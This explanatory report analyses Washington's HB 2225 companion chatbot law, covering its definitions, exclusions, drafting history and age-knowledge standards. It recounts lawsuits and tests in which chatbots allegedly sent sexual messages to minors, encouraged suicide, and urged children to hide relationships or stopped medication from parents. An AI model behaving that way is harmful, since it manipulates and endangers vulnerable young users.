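# Protections for minors in Washington's companion chatbot law, HB 2225

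## What is HB 2225, and which chatbots does it cover?

HB 2225 is a Washington State law on AI companion chatbots, programs that a person can talk to day after day as they would to a friend or partner. Governor Bob Ferguson, who had asked for the bill, signed it on 24 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to tell users that the chatbot is not human and to have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm. Companies have further duties to users under 18. Bill Sponsor, a legislation tracker, lists the law as Chapter 168 of the 2026 Laws. It forms a new chapter in Title 19 of the Revised Code of Washington (RCW), which covers business regulation. The state and injured users can enforce HB 2225 through the Consumer Protection Act, which is in the same title.

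The law does not take effect until January 2027, so as of early December 2026 there is no record of enforcement and no evidence of any effect on children. The available sources are the law's text and a good deal of commentary, much of it written by law firms in the weeks around the signing. In *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026), the law firm BakerHostetler compared the statute with those of California, New York and Oregon and judged its protections for minors the most robust of the four. By September there were twelve such state laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). How much Washington's law protects children depends partly on how many chatbots it covers.

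### Two layers of duties

The Washington State Legislature passed the bill as *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), a short text with nine sections, three of which contain the duties.

Sections 3 and 5 protect users of all ages. Section 3 requires the operator, roughly the company that offers the chatbot, to disclose that the chatbot is artificial at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours during it. The operator must also take measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human. Section 5 bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and for referring users to help.

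Section 4 adds requirements that apply if the operator knows that the user is a minor or if the chatbot is "directed to minors". The operator must then give the reminder every hour. It must also take measures against sexually explicit content, "suggestive dialogue" and "manipulative engagement techniques", which are ways of drawing a minor into an emotional relationship with the chatbot or keeping the minor in one.

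When a 15-year-old uses a general-audience app whose operator does not know the user's age, Section 4 does not apply, but the teenager still gets the reminder every three hours and is covered by the crisis protocol. If the app does not meet the definition of a companion chatbot, none of these protections apply.

### The definition, element by element

To count as an "AI companion chatbot", a product must meet every part of the definition. It must be an artificial intelligence system, which the statute defines in terms of machine learning and statistical models trained on data, so a support bot that follows a hand-written script doesn't qualify. The product must also have a natural language interface, meaning that people can talk to it in ordinary sentences, and it must give "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs, including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features". Anthropomorphic features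 are human traits such as a name, a personality or a voice. The word "including" suggests that they are one way for responses to be human-like, not a separate requirement.

Almost any chatbot built on a current language model passes those tests, so whether the definition covers it depends on the last element, which requires the system to be "able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

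The word "able" is important. *The Rest of the West*, a report from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group that follows these bills, points out that the law is triggered by capability rather than intent, so it could cover coaching assistants, tutoring systems and general-purpose chatbots even if companionship is not their main function. Marketing a product as a homework helper does not exempt it. The law's scope also depends heavily on the words "relationship" and "interaction", which the legislature did not define.

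For software, "sustaining a relationship" probably means something like remembering the user between sessions. A chatbot can be warm for an hour without memory, but to pick up where it left off the next day, it has to store details such as the user's name, a coming exam or a quarrel with a best friend. *Washington Legislature Passes Consumer-Facing Interactive AI Bill with Private Right of Action* (Pinto and Nalaschi, 2026), written by two lawyers at the firm Troutman, concludes that the definition could arguably cover many commonly used chatbots, so long as they recognise users between sessions.

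A chatbot may not need stored memory to meet the definition. An earlier draft's definition included retaining information from past sessions, but the final wording does not. Section 3 requires a notice at the beginning of each interaction and again during long ones, which suggests that an interaction is something like one sitting. On that reading, a user who reopens the same saved conversation every evening has had many interactions with a chatbot that can draw on all the earlier ones, even if it has no separate memory feature. However, a court could hold that recalling a few facts about someone is not a relationship.

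Other states define these chatbots differently. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026), a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes Oregon's definition as narrower because it depends on behaviour: the system must retain information, ask unprompted questions on emotional topics and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have wider definitions, which, according to Eichen's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*, cover any publicly available service that primarily simulates human conversation, with no relationship required. Washington's definition falls between these and is close to California's. California's adds a phrase about being capable of meeting a user's "social needs", which Gluck thinks may widen it. But the phrase follows an "and", so it looks more like an additional condition, which would make Washington's definition wider than California's.

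BakerHostetler argued that Washington's legislature "sought a narrow definition" of companion chatbots, because the exclusions repeatedly refer to emotional responses, open-ended companionship and sustained relationships. Other parts of the law give this reading some support. The legislature's findings in section 1 are about "digital companionship" and the imitation of empathy and intimacy, and companies arguing for a narrow reading could cite the provision that the definitions apply "unless the context clearly requires otherwise". But the exclusions also suggest a broader reading, since the legislature would not have needed to exempt customer service bots if the definition didn't otherwise cover them. BakerHostetler itself advised companies with purely functional chatbots to consider safeguards that keep users from building an ongoing relationship with the chatbots.

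### Operators, users and minors

An operator is any person or entity that "makes available or controls access to" a companion chatbot for users in Washington. The definition sets no minimum size and does not require the company to be based in the state. It puts the duties on whoever offers the chatbot to the public. Eichen explains that this organisation is responsible for compliance whichever language model the chatbot uses, so a small start-up that builds a companion app on a large laboratory's model is itself an operator. In Gluck's view, "controls access" may extend the term slightly further.

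A user is a natural person who interacts with the chatbot "for personal use" and is not its operator, its developer or an agent of either. Pinto and Nalaschi read this as excluding AI that employees use at work and AI that one business supplies to another. The definition does not make clear whether someone who uses a work account to talk about a divorce counts as a user.

The law defines a minor as anyone under 18 and gives all minors the same protections, whether they are 7 or 17.

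### The four exclusions

The legislature took four kinds of product out of the definition, each on conditions.

| Product | What it must be | What ends the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Business tool | A bot with no use beyond business operations, productivity and analysis, internal research, technical assistance or customer service | It sustains a relationship across interactions *and* produces outputs likely to elicit emotional responses |
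| Video game character | A feature of a game or gaming system that gives only game-related replies | It can discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or hold a conversation on other matters outside the game |
| Voice speaker | A stand-alone consumer device that works as a speaker and voice-activated assistant | It sustains a relationship across interactions *or* produces outputs likely to elicit emotional responses |
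| Educational tool | A narrowly tailored tool for school or instructional settings, solely for specific learning objectives in a curriculum | It provides open-ended conversational companionship |

Read literally, the "and" in the business bot exclusion means a bot loses it only by doing both things, while the "or" in the speaker exclusion means a speaker loses it by doing either. A speaker that remembers a household's earlier conversations therefore loses its exclusion even if it answers in a flat tone, while a customer service bot with the same memory and tone keeps its exclusion.

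Pinto and Nalaschi found the business exclusion close to circular. Its first condition, sustaining a relationship, restates part of the definition, so a bot that needs the exclusion will usually have met that condition already. The overlap is not complete, because the definition covers a bot that is *able* to sustain a relationship, while the exclusion fails only for one that *does*. Whether the exclusion applies therefore depends almost entirely on the phrase "likely to elicit emotional responses". The statute does not define this phrase, and even a polite message refusing a refund elicits an emotional response in most people. It is also unclear who would measure the emotion, or how.

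Some summaries make the exclusions sound broader than they are. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) described software used solely for customer service or productivity as excluded from both states' laws, but did not mention Washington's condition on that exclusion. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) listed "general virtual assistants" among the excluded products. The statute's only exclusion for virtual assistants applies to those in stand-alone speakers, so it does not exempt an assistant on a phone or website.

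A product that loses its exclusion does not automatically come under the law. It still has to meet the definition.

### Five cases

Role-play companion apps whose characters keep up a friendship or romance from one day to the next clearly meet every element of the definition. Such an app could avoid coverage as a game only if its characters were unable to talk about anything else. The best-known example is Character.AI, whose users create AI "characters" and talk with them. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that the company settled several lawsuits in January 2026 alleging that its products had harmed teenagers. Character.AI is now in bankruptcy proceedings, where Washington's attorney general and other states have asked for protections for children in any sale, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AG Brown seeks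 consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. A buyer that kept the service running for people in Washington would become its operator under the law.

A general assistant with memory, such as ChatGPT, is the most important case because so many people use one. It gives adaptive, human-like answers, and it can remember what a user confided in earlier weeks. None of the law's exclusions fits it. The business exclusion covers bots used *only* for the listed purposes, and people use ChatGPT for much more. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, observed that people often use all-purpose services like these in companion-like ways.

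HB 2225 has no clause that exempts general-purpose assistants as such, and the better reading is that it covers an assistant with memory switched on, though a court could disagree. NPR reported that some of the 2026 state chatbot laws contain language exempting most popular chatbots. OpenAI's best argument would be that remembering your dietary preferences does not give an assistant a relationship with you. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026), a guide for employers, gives that argument some support by suggesting that they ask whether a bot's primary purpose is business or social. That is a sensible way to gauge risk, but primary purpose is not part of the law's definition.

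HB 2225 could cover some customer service bots but not others. A shop's bot that looks up an order, answers and forgets the customer probably doesn't meet the definition of a companion chatbot. The law is less clear about a bot with a name and a cheerful personality that remembers customers' past purchases and asks about their lives. According to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026), neither Oregon nor Washington made clear the status of customer service bots that retain user information and personalise their replies. Zweifel-Keegan thinks a company that uses a chatbot to build brand loyalty "may easily stray" into companion territory. Whether the business exclusion applies would depend on whether the bot's chat is likely to elicit emotional responses, which is largely the aim of building brand loyalty.

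The law excludes a video game character such as an innkeeper who can talk only about quests and the price of ale. If the studio connects the innkeeper to an open-ended language model, and the character will discuss a player's bad day at school, the exclusion no longer applies. The character then counts as a companion chatbot only if it can also sustain a relationship across interactions, so an innkeeper who forgets the player at the end of each session may still fall outside the law. The word "cannot" in the exclusion is harder to apply, because players can often talk language models out of their restrictions. The statute doesn't indicate whether a character that refuses to discuss self-harm nearly every time is one that "cannot" discuss it.

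Last, a tutor that drills fractions in line with a school's curriculum fits the educational exclusion. The exclusion covers the tool, not the institution. The version of the bill that first passed the House exempted educational entities from the definition of operator, but the final text dropped that exemption. A tutor that also chats freely about the pupil's life risks losing the exclusion, and Gluck expects that more interactive tools could still fall in scope. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a child uses the same fractions tutor alone at home, which may or may not be an "instructional setting". The answer matters more for the tutor than for the shop, because a tutor for schoolchildren is a likely candidate for a chatbot "directed to minors". If it is a companion chatbot at all, it probably carries both layers of duties.

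### What "reasonable measures" means

Most of HB 2225's duties about what a covered chatbot may produce are qualified by the word "reasonable". The operator must "implement reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from claiming to be human, producing sexual content with minors, using manipulative techniques on them, and encouraging self-harm. The protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts must also include "reasonable methods".

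Whether an operator meets this standard depends on its effort. Suppose two companies' chatbots each send one romantic message to a user the company knows is 14. The first company tested for this before launch, filtered the outputs, watched for complaints and fixed the fault within days. It may well have complied with the law, while the second company, which did none of this, has very likely broken it. Language models vary their answers from one conversation to the next, so a rule requiring perfect results would put almost every operator in breach.

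Reasonable efforts are not enough to meet some of the law's requirements. An operator must give the notices on schedule, have a crisis protocol that refers users to help, and publish the protocol's details.

Tobey and colleagues found that the state laws usually protect minors by requiring "reasonable measures", with Connecticut as the notable exception. Connecticut forbids offering a companion bot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions, which shifts the focus from the company's efforts to the product itself. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) notes that Washington's law, unlike California's and Oregon's, sets no clinical or evidence-based standard for crisis detection.

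Critics objected to the bill's vagueness before it passed. The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), testimony from a free-market think tank, supported the aim of protecting minors but called for "clearly defined, testable, and objective requirements" based on concrete product features. The complaint has some merit, because HB 2225 names no test that a company could run to learn whether its measures suffice. A state agency could clarify the requirements through rules, and Colorado's attorney general proposed some in August 2026. HB 2225 gives no agency that job, so judges in Washington will mostly have to define "reasonable" through individual lawsuits.

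## Why did Washington pass it, and how did the bill change on the way?

Washington's lawmakers wrote HB 2225 in response to a small number of teenage suicides and the lawsuits that followed. Lisa Wellman, the Democrat who sponsored the Senate's version, said reports of people dying by suicide after long conversations with chatbots had alarmed her (Sanford, 2026, *Washington state lawmakers look to protect minors from AI chatbots*).

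### The deaths and the lawsuits

State officials were discussing these cases before the bill existed. In an October 2025 presentation, *AI Companion Chatbots Under Review*, Washington's chief privacy officer, Katy Ruckle, counted three lawsuits by parents whose children, aged 13, 14 and 16, had died by suicide after using companion chatbots.

The 14-year-old was Sewell Setzer III, whose mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in Florida. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Setzer had sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character before his death. The legal filings describe an intense emotional relationship with the chatbot, and Garcia alleges that it encouraged him to kill himself.

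Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, also used Character.AI. Her mother, Cynthia Montoya, had never heard of the app and thought Juliana was texting friends, according to CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025). CBS reporters read more than 300 pages of Juliana's chats with one character and found that she had told it 55 times that she felt suicidal. Her parents allege that the company's chatbots sent her sexually explicit messages and did not respond adequately to her pleas for help. Character.AI said it had "always prioritized safety for all users".

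Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, talked to ChatGPT. His family alleges that it went from helping with homework to acting as a "suicide coach", and that it discouraged him from letting his family see his distress. Ruckle's slides quote Senate testimony that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times more often than Adam did. OpenAI denies that its product was responsible for his death. A chatbot law limited to dedicated companion apps would not cover ChatGPT.

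CNN's Duffy reported that, according to a court filing of 7 January 2026, shortly before Washington's session began, Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, Duffy reported. Nolan describes these as settlements in principle, with no admission of liability in the filings. In 2025, a federal judge had allowed Garcia's product liability claims to proceed, but if the settlements hold, no jury will decide whether a chatbot caused her son's death. Litigation against OpenAI has grown since. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed in October; Washington's was not among them.

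By then Character.AI had already changed its product. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. CBS reporters tested the restriction that December and found it easy to lie about their age. When they told a chatbot that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared, but they could dismiss it and keep chatting.

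Before the ban, two researchers at the advocacy group Parents Together spent 50 hours on Character.AI posing as children and teenagers. They logged more than 600 instances of harm, or about one every five minutes. A chatbot playing an art teacher offered a romantic relationship to a researcher posing as a 10-year-old, on the condition that she hide it from her parents. The test shows that the chatbots would behave this way with someone who presented herself as a child, but not how often an ordinary teenager would encounter such harm, because the researchers were campaigners looking for it.

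### How many teenagers use them

The best-known figures come from a survey that the non-profit Common Sense Media published in July 2025. Nolan reports that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and that more than half used them regularly. About one in three had used them for social interaction and relationships, which is the more useful figure for judging HB 2225. According to Sanford, these uses included emotional support, friendship, romantic role-play and conversation practice. The survey came before Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors, so habits may have changed. Polling cited in Ruckle's slides found that only 37% of parents knew their children were using AI companions.

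OpenAI reported in October 2025 that more than a million ChatGPT users a week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to The Daily Herald's *How Washington state lawmakers want to regulate AI* (2026). The figure includes users of all ages, out of a total of hundreds of millions, and does not measure whether the conversations helped or harmed them.

Amy Harris of the Washington Technology Industry Association, a trade group, told lawmakers they risked basing the law on "rare, horrific outliers". This is a fair criticism of the evidence, since neither the lawsuits nor the surveys give a rate of harm. But when millions of teenagers use a product, even a low rate means many are harmed. And the case for referring a suicidal user to a crisis line doesn't depend on proof that the chatbot made the user suicidal.

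### The legislature's findings

Section 1 of the act sets out the legislature's reasons. The legislature accepts that companion chatbots may have benefits, "such as accessible emotional support and engagement", but lists the risks to minors: emotional dependency, exposure to sexual material, and the reinforcement of harmful thoughts, including thoughts of suicide. It says it wanted a separate law for chatbots because, unlike social media and video games, they are "uniquely capable of imitating empathy, affection, or intimacy".

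These are statements of belief and purpose, and the section cites no studies. A court could still use them to work out what an unclear duty is for. They are less helpful on manipulation, because the statement of intent mentions sexual content and recurring reminders when describing protections for minors but omits manipulative techniques, which take up more of section 4 than anything else. This is probably because the sponsors wrote the findings when the bill listed only three techniques, and the legislature barely changed the findings afterwards.

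### From request to final vote

Governor Ferguson made the bill one of his priorities for the session. His adviser Beau Perschbacher told a House committee that the governor had read the reports about teenage suicide and mentioned his own children when discussing AI. Representative Lisa Callan, a Democrat from Issaquah, prefiled HB 2225 on 31 December 2025, and Wellman prefiled a companion bill, SB 5984, a week later. Lawmakers in at least 27 states introduced chatbot bills in 2026, according to OPB's *Washington lawmakers move forward with guardrails on AI detection, chatbots* (2026).

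The House committee heard testimony on 14 January. Callan and Perschbacher spoke for the bill, and Perschbacher said it would put Washington "at the forefront" of regulating these products. Katie Davis, who co-directs the University of Washington's Center for Digital Youth, described new "manipulative designs" that keep teenagers talking about highly personal topics. Harris spoke against the bill, mainly because it would let individuals sue. Jon Pincus, who writes a privacy newsletter, took the formal position "other" and asked for stronger protections. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include large technology firms, also chose "other" in its letter to the Senate committee but criticised most of the bill (CCIA, 2026).

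FastDemocracy's *Concerning regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots*, a log of the bill's progress, records three floor votes:

- The House passed it 69–28 on 17 February.
- The Senate amended it and passed it 43–5 on 6 March.
- The House accepted the Senate's changes, 74–21, on 11 March.

Some of the bill's critics voted for it. Representative Barnard, the senior minority member of the House committee, tried to reserve enforcement for the attorney general, but voted for the bill both times. In the Senate, Republican Matt Boehnke had told Axios (*Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations*) that he feared some Democratic AI proposals would stifle innovation. The Senate rejected his amendment to HB 2225, but he still voted for the bill.

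The Senate passed the companion bill, SB 5984, by 38–11 on 12 February, but it then stalled in the House, according to FastDemocracy's log of the bill. In *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots)*, Pincus guessed that the sponsors advanced both bills so that either chamber could take up whichever fitted its schedule. SB 5984 never became law, but its text strongly influenced HB 2225.

### Four versions of the bill

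The drafts show which protections lawmakers strengthened and which they gave up. The table compares four versions: the Washington State Legislature's original *House Bill 2225* (2025), the committee's *Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), the version the Legislature printed after the House floor vote, and the final act.

| Provision | Original, 31 December | Committee, 23 January | House floor, 17 February | Final text, 6 March |
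|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of unprompted personal or emotional questions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Trigger for minors' protections | Operator knows the user is a minor | Operator knows, or chatbot is directed to minors | Same as committee | Same as committee |
| Disclosure to all users | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Always | Always | Always |
| Reminder to minors | Every three hours | Every hour | Every hour | Every hour |
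| Manipulative techniques listed | 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Duty on manipulation | Prohibit it | Prohibit it | Reasonable measures | Reasonable measures |
| Notice that the chatbot is not a health professional | No | Yes | No | No |
| Number of crisis referrals | Operator publishes it | Operator reports it to the attorney general | Operator publishes it | Operator publishes it |
| Exemption for underlying AI models | Yes | Yes | No | No |

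The committee's January substitute, sponsored by Representative Thomas, made most of the early gains for minors. It added chatbots "directed to minors" as a second trigger for the extra duties, so an operator of a chatbot built for children could no longer avoid those duties by not learning users' ages. It also defined what an operator "knows" about age, but that definition was removed in February. The substitute shortened the interval between reminders for minors from three hours to one and added romantic role-play to the list of manipulative techniques.

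The committee also required operators to tell all users that they were talking to software. The original bill required this notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, though known minors were to get it regardless. The change therefore mattered most for adults and for teenagers whose age the operator didn't know. CCIA had criticized the "reasonable person" test as too subjective, while Pincus saw it as a possible loophole for operators. Removing the test addressed both complaints, although CCIA had not asked for a notice in every case.

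**The new definition.** The original bill covered a chatbot only if it remembered earlier sessions, kept up a dialogue on personal matters, and asked "unprompted or unsolicited personal or emotion-based questions". The wording closely follows AB 1064, a California bill that Ruckle had quoted in her slides. Pincus pointed out in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments* that a developer could easily get round the last test by having the chatbot make leading statements instead, or say it had a question and wait for the user to invite it. CCIA objected that the same phrase might cover customer service bots and wellness apps.

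The Senate dropped the test on 12 February, when it passed the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 5984* (2026). The House put the same definition into HB 2225 five days later. The new wording largely matches the California Senate Judiciary Committee's description of the law California did enact.

This was probably the most important change to the bill. News reports in January described the bill as covering ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, but under the original text their makers could have argued that an assistant which mostly waits for instructions doesn't ask unprompted emotional questions. The February definition rules out that argument, which, if accepted, would have left the product in Adam Raine's case outside the law.

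The same February rewrite added four manipulative techniques to the list: promoting isolation or exclusive reliance on the chatbot, encouraging secrecy from parents, discouraging breaks, and soliciting purchases to keep the relationship going. But it also weakened operators' duty to "prohibit" the listed techniques, requiring them only to "implement reasonable measures to prohibit" them. In the same way, the legislature weakened the ban on chatbots claiming to be human, which the committee had added in January, and the duty to prevent content that encourages self-harm.

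It looks like a compromise with the industry, though that is an inference from the drafts. By 20 February the trade group TechNet had told a House committee that it would not oppose the companion bill, according to an AI-generated summary of the hearing, Citizen Portal's *Washington committee hears experts and students on bill to regulate AI* (2026). TechNet still had concerns about private lawsuits.

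The January substitute also required operators to tell anyone seeking medical or mental health advice that the chatbot was not a health care professional and that people should not use it for such advice. Both chambers removed this requirement in February. The Parents Together tests suggest why it might have been useful. A "therapist" character on Character.AI advised a researcher posing as a 13-year-old to stop taking antidepressants and showed her how to hide this from her mother. Under the final law, the advice to hide it could count as a manipulative technique, and a chatbot that claimed to be a human therapist would contradict the required disclosure that it is artificial. But the law does not require a chatbot that admits to being artificial to say that it is not a health care professional.

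**Underlying models.** The original bill exempted general-purpose AI models unless someone offered them as companions or they "behave as an AI companion". The House deleted this exemption on 17 February. Perschbacher later defended the deletion as a way to reduce ambiguity, according to Citizen Portal. The deletion affects AI laboratories less than it seems to, because the same rewrite removed the word "develops" from the definition of operator. Building a model therefore does not by itself make a laboratory an operator.

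The Senate made the last changes in March, mostly to the bill's scope. It replaced the House's broad carve-out for education with an exemption close to the one the Washington State PTA had requested at the February hearing, which would cover only classroom tools that don't simulate companionship. It widened the video game exclusion to cover gaming systems and applications. It also corrected the crisis protocol by restoring the original term "self-harm". Since January the House text had referred to "expressions of harm" by users, which could have included threats against other people.

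Supporters of the bill did not get everything they wanted. At the February hearing, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University, Jared Moore of Stanford and the independent researcher Eric Lin urged lawmakers to ban manipulative techniques for adults as well. Pincus argued that this would protect children better, because a teenager whose age the operator doesn't know would be covered without any age check. The legislature kept the ban limited to minors. The final law also has no rule on what operators may do with a child's conversations. Ruckle had listed privacy among the main risks to children, and Pincus had proposed treating everything a user tells a companion chatbot as health data under the state's My Health My Data Act.

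## When must a company treat a user as a minor?

The extra protections in section 4 apply "if the operator knows" that the user is a minor, or if the chatbot "is directed to minors". The legislature defined neither phrase and gave no agency the power to define them by rule, so a company preparing for January has to guess how a judge will interpret them. The act does not require companies to ask users their age.

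### What it means to "know"

Under the narrowest reading, an operator knows that a user is a minor only when it has an explicit record of age, such as a date of birth on the account. The law firm BakerHostetler thinks a court could read the law much more broadly and find that a company knew because the user said so in a chat, because a profile referred indirectly to the user's age, or because other people on a service with social features commented on it or reported it. The firm expects defendants to argue for a narrower reading.

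Having reason to believe that a user is a minor probably doesn't count as knowing it under Washington's law. Oregon's law, signed a week after Washington's, also covers users whom the operator "has reason to believe" are minors. Washington's has no such words, and a judge would find it hard to read them in. Gluck describes Washington's standard as "actual knowledge". Carelessness about a user's age therefore shouldn't count as knowing, but deliberately avoiding finding out might. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts sometimes treat a person as knowing a fact if they strongly suspect it and take steps to avoid confirming it.

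The act also leaves open whether a company knows that a user is a minor when that information is only in its computers, such as in a sentence in a chat log or a label that software attached to the account. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn at work, but employees don't read most chats.

### When a chatbot is "directed to minors"

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), the federal law on collecting personal data from children under 13, can help interpret HB 2225's test because it has the same two-part structure. COPPA applies to services directed to children and to operators with actual knowledge that they are collecting data from a child. HB 2225 doesn't mention COPPA, but it is enforced through Washington's Consumer Protection Act, under which judges should look to federal court decisions and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders on similar matters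 for guidance.

Under its COPPA rule, the FTC decides whether a service is directed to children by weighing factors that include its subject matter, visual content, animated characters, child-oriented activities, music, language and advertising, the age of any models, and the presence of celebrities who appeal to children. The FTC also considers evidence about who uses the service and whom the company meant to attract. A talking storybook bear for eight-year-olds would easily count as directed to children.

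The factors are less useful for identifying services aimed at teenagers. Cartoon animals help to distinguish a service for small children from one for adults, but a romance app that appeals to 16-year-olds can look much like one that appeals to 22-year-olds. For those products a court would probably have to rely on marketing plans, adverts and the company's own research into its audience. Gluck thinks the phrase could cover services whose features or marketing appeal to children, but she calls its application ambiguous.

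Character.AI shows how hard the question can be. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a filing by state attorneys general, which cites company records showing more than 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, more than 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. That is a lot of children, but a tenth of the accounts hardly proves that the whole service was aimed at them. The test in section 4, however, is whether the *chatbot* is directed to minors, and Character.AI offers many chatbots. Some are children's cartoon characters, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). A plaintiff could argue that one of those is directed to minors even if the platform as a whole is not. COPPA offers some support for this approach, since it can apply to just part of a website.

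If a chatbot is directed to minors, the operator's duties mostly don't depend on whether it knows a particular user's age. Even an adult user should get the hourly reminder. The duty on sexual content is narrower, covering only content and dialogue "with minors". The operator of a minor-directed chatbot could in theory allow such content for adults, but it would first have to be sure that they were adults.

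### Four users

Suppose four 15-year-olds in Washington use the same companion app, which is not directed to minors. All four get the protections that cover every user. Whether each teenager also gets the protections in section 4 depends on what the operator "knows".

| What the operator has | Narrow reading of "knows" | Broad reading of "knows" |
|---|---|---|
| A birth date of 2011, entered at sign-up | Minors' protections apply | Minors' protections apply |
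| A mention of ninth grade in a chat | General protections only | Minors' protections probably apply |
| A score from its own model: probably 15 | General protections only, unless it moves the user to a version for teenagers | Minors' protections probably apply |
| Nothing | General protections only | General protections only |

The question is easiest to answer when a user has given the company a birth date. The FTC has long taken the view under COPPA that a service that asks for a user's age and receives an answer has actual knowledge of that age, and a Washington court seems unlikely to require more.

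A mention of ninth grade is weaker evidence. Most ninth-graders are 14 or 15, and "I'm in ninth grade and I hate it" is close to BakerHostetler's example of a minor who self-identifies. But a request for help with a ninth-grade reading list could also come from a parent or teacher. The case gets stronger if the chatbot's replies reflect the user's age, as they did in tests described in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by an arm of Common Sense Media. Testers using accounts registered to 19-year-olds told ChatGPT that they were 13. Its replies acknowledged this, once stating the age correctly, but the accounts stayed in the adult version. A company could still argue that a language model's output isn't corporate knowledge, though that would be an uncomfortable argument to make to a jury.

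A model's estimate of a user's age will matter most, because large companies now produce such estimates routinely. An estimate of "probably 15" gives the company reason to believe the user is a minor, which would satisfy Oregon's standard, but in ordinary English it falls short of knowing. If the company then moves the user to a version built for teenagers, that version is very likely "directed to minors", and section 4 applies on that basis. A company that ignores the estimate is in a worse position, because it has a record of a strong suspicion and chose not to act on it.

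A minor who gives no sign of their age gets no extra protection under either reading. This is the largest gap in the law's coverage of minors, and it also applies to a 15-year-old who enters a false birth date and gives no other clue.

### How companies estimate age now

In January 2026, two months before Governor Ferguson signed the law, OpenAI began to roll out age prediction, which estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may use the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how long the account has existed. It can override the birth date a user gave at sign-up.

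Since August, users predicted to be under 18 have been placed in ChatGPT for Teens. Users who give their age as 13 to 17 are also placed there. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that OpenAI's rules bar this version from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. An adult placed there by mistake can get out by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an identity-checking company.

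The help page says age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The only figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which, according to Sherwood News, reported in March 2026 that the system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. If that is the share of minors it missed, about one in eight minors was getting the adult version. The Decoder put the number of misclassified minors in the millions. The system may have improved since.

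In tests published in October, the Youth AI Safety Institute sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The testers started more than 160 new chats, both during and after school hours. They talked about starting puberty, locker combinations, summer camp and middle-school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. None of the accounts moved to the teen version. The tests don't establish an error rate, because they used only a few accounts and a system that looks at account history may need more than a week. The result still isn't reassuring, because a child who signs up with a false age could have a lot of conversations in a week.

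The system also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who see having to prove their age as an invasion of privacy. No rate is available for these errors either.

Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s went further than anything OpenAI did. The company told Fortune (2025) that it was adding an age-assurance system to enforce the ban. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the system combines the company's own tools with Persona's. Character.AI does not appear to have published an error rate. In their October filing, the attorneys general objected that the ban applies only to users the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it, and that it doesn't cover a feature called Stories. They also pointed out that the ban is voluntary, so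 a buyer of the company could drop it.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai said on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform and was committed to upholding its safety standards. The sale must still go before the bankruptcy court this month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). HB 2225 would not stop the new owner from reopening open-ended chats to teenagers in Washington, but it would require the section 4 protections for those the owner knew to be minors.

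### Does the law reward companies for not looking?

One objection to the knowledge standard is that it penalises companies that ask users' ages. A company that asks for birth dates will learn that some of its users are 15 and take on duties towards them. A rival that doesn't ask can offer the same teenagers romantic role-play without breaching section 4, so long as its chatbot isn't directed to minors.

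The Reason Foundation objected for nearly the opposite reason, arguing in February testimony that the bill pushed operators towards age verification without telling them what steps to take. It said operators would respond by collecting too much personal information or by cutting all users off from some lawful services.

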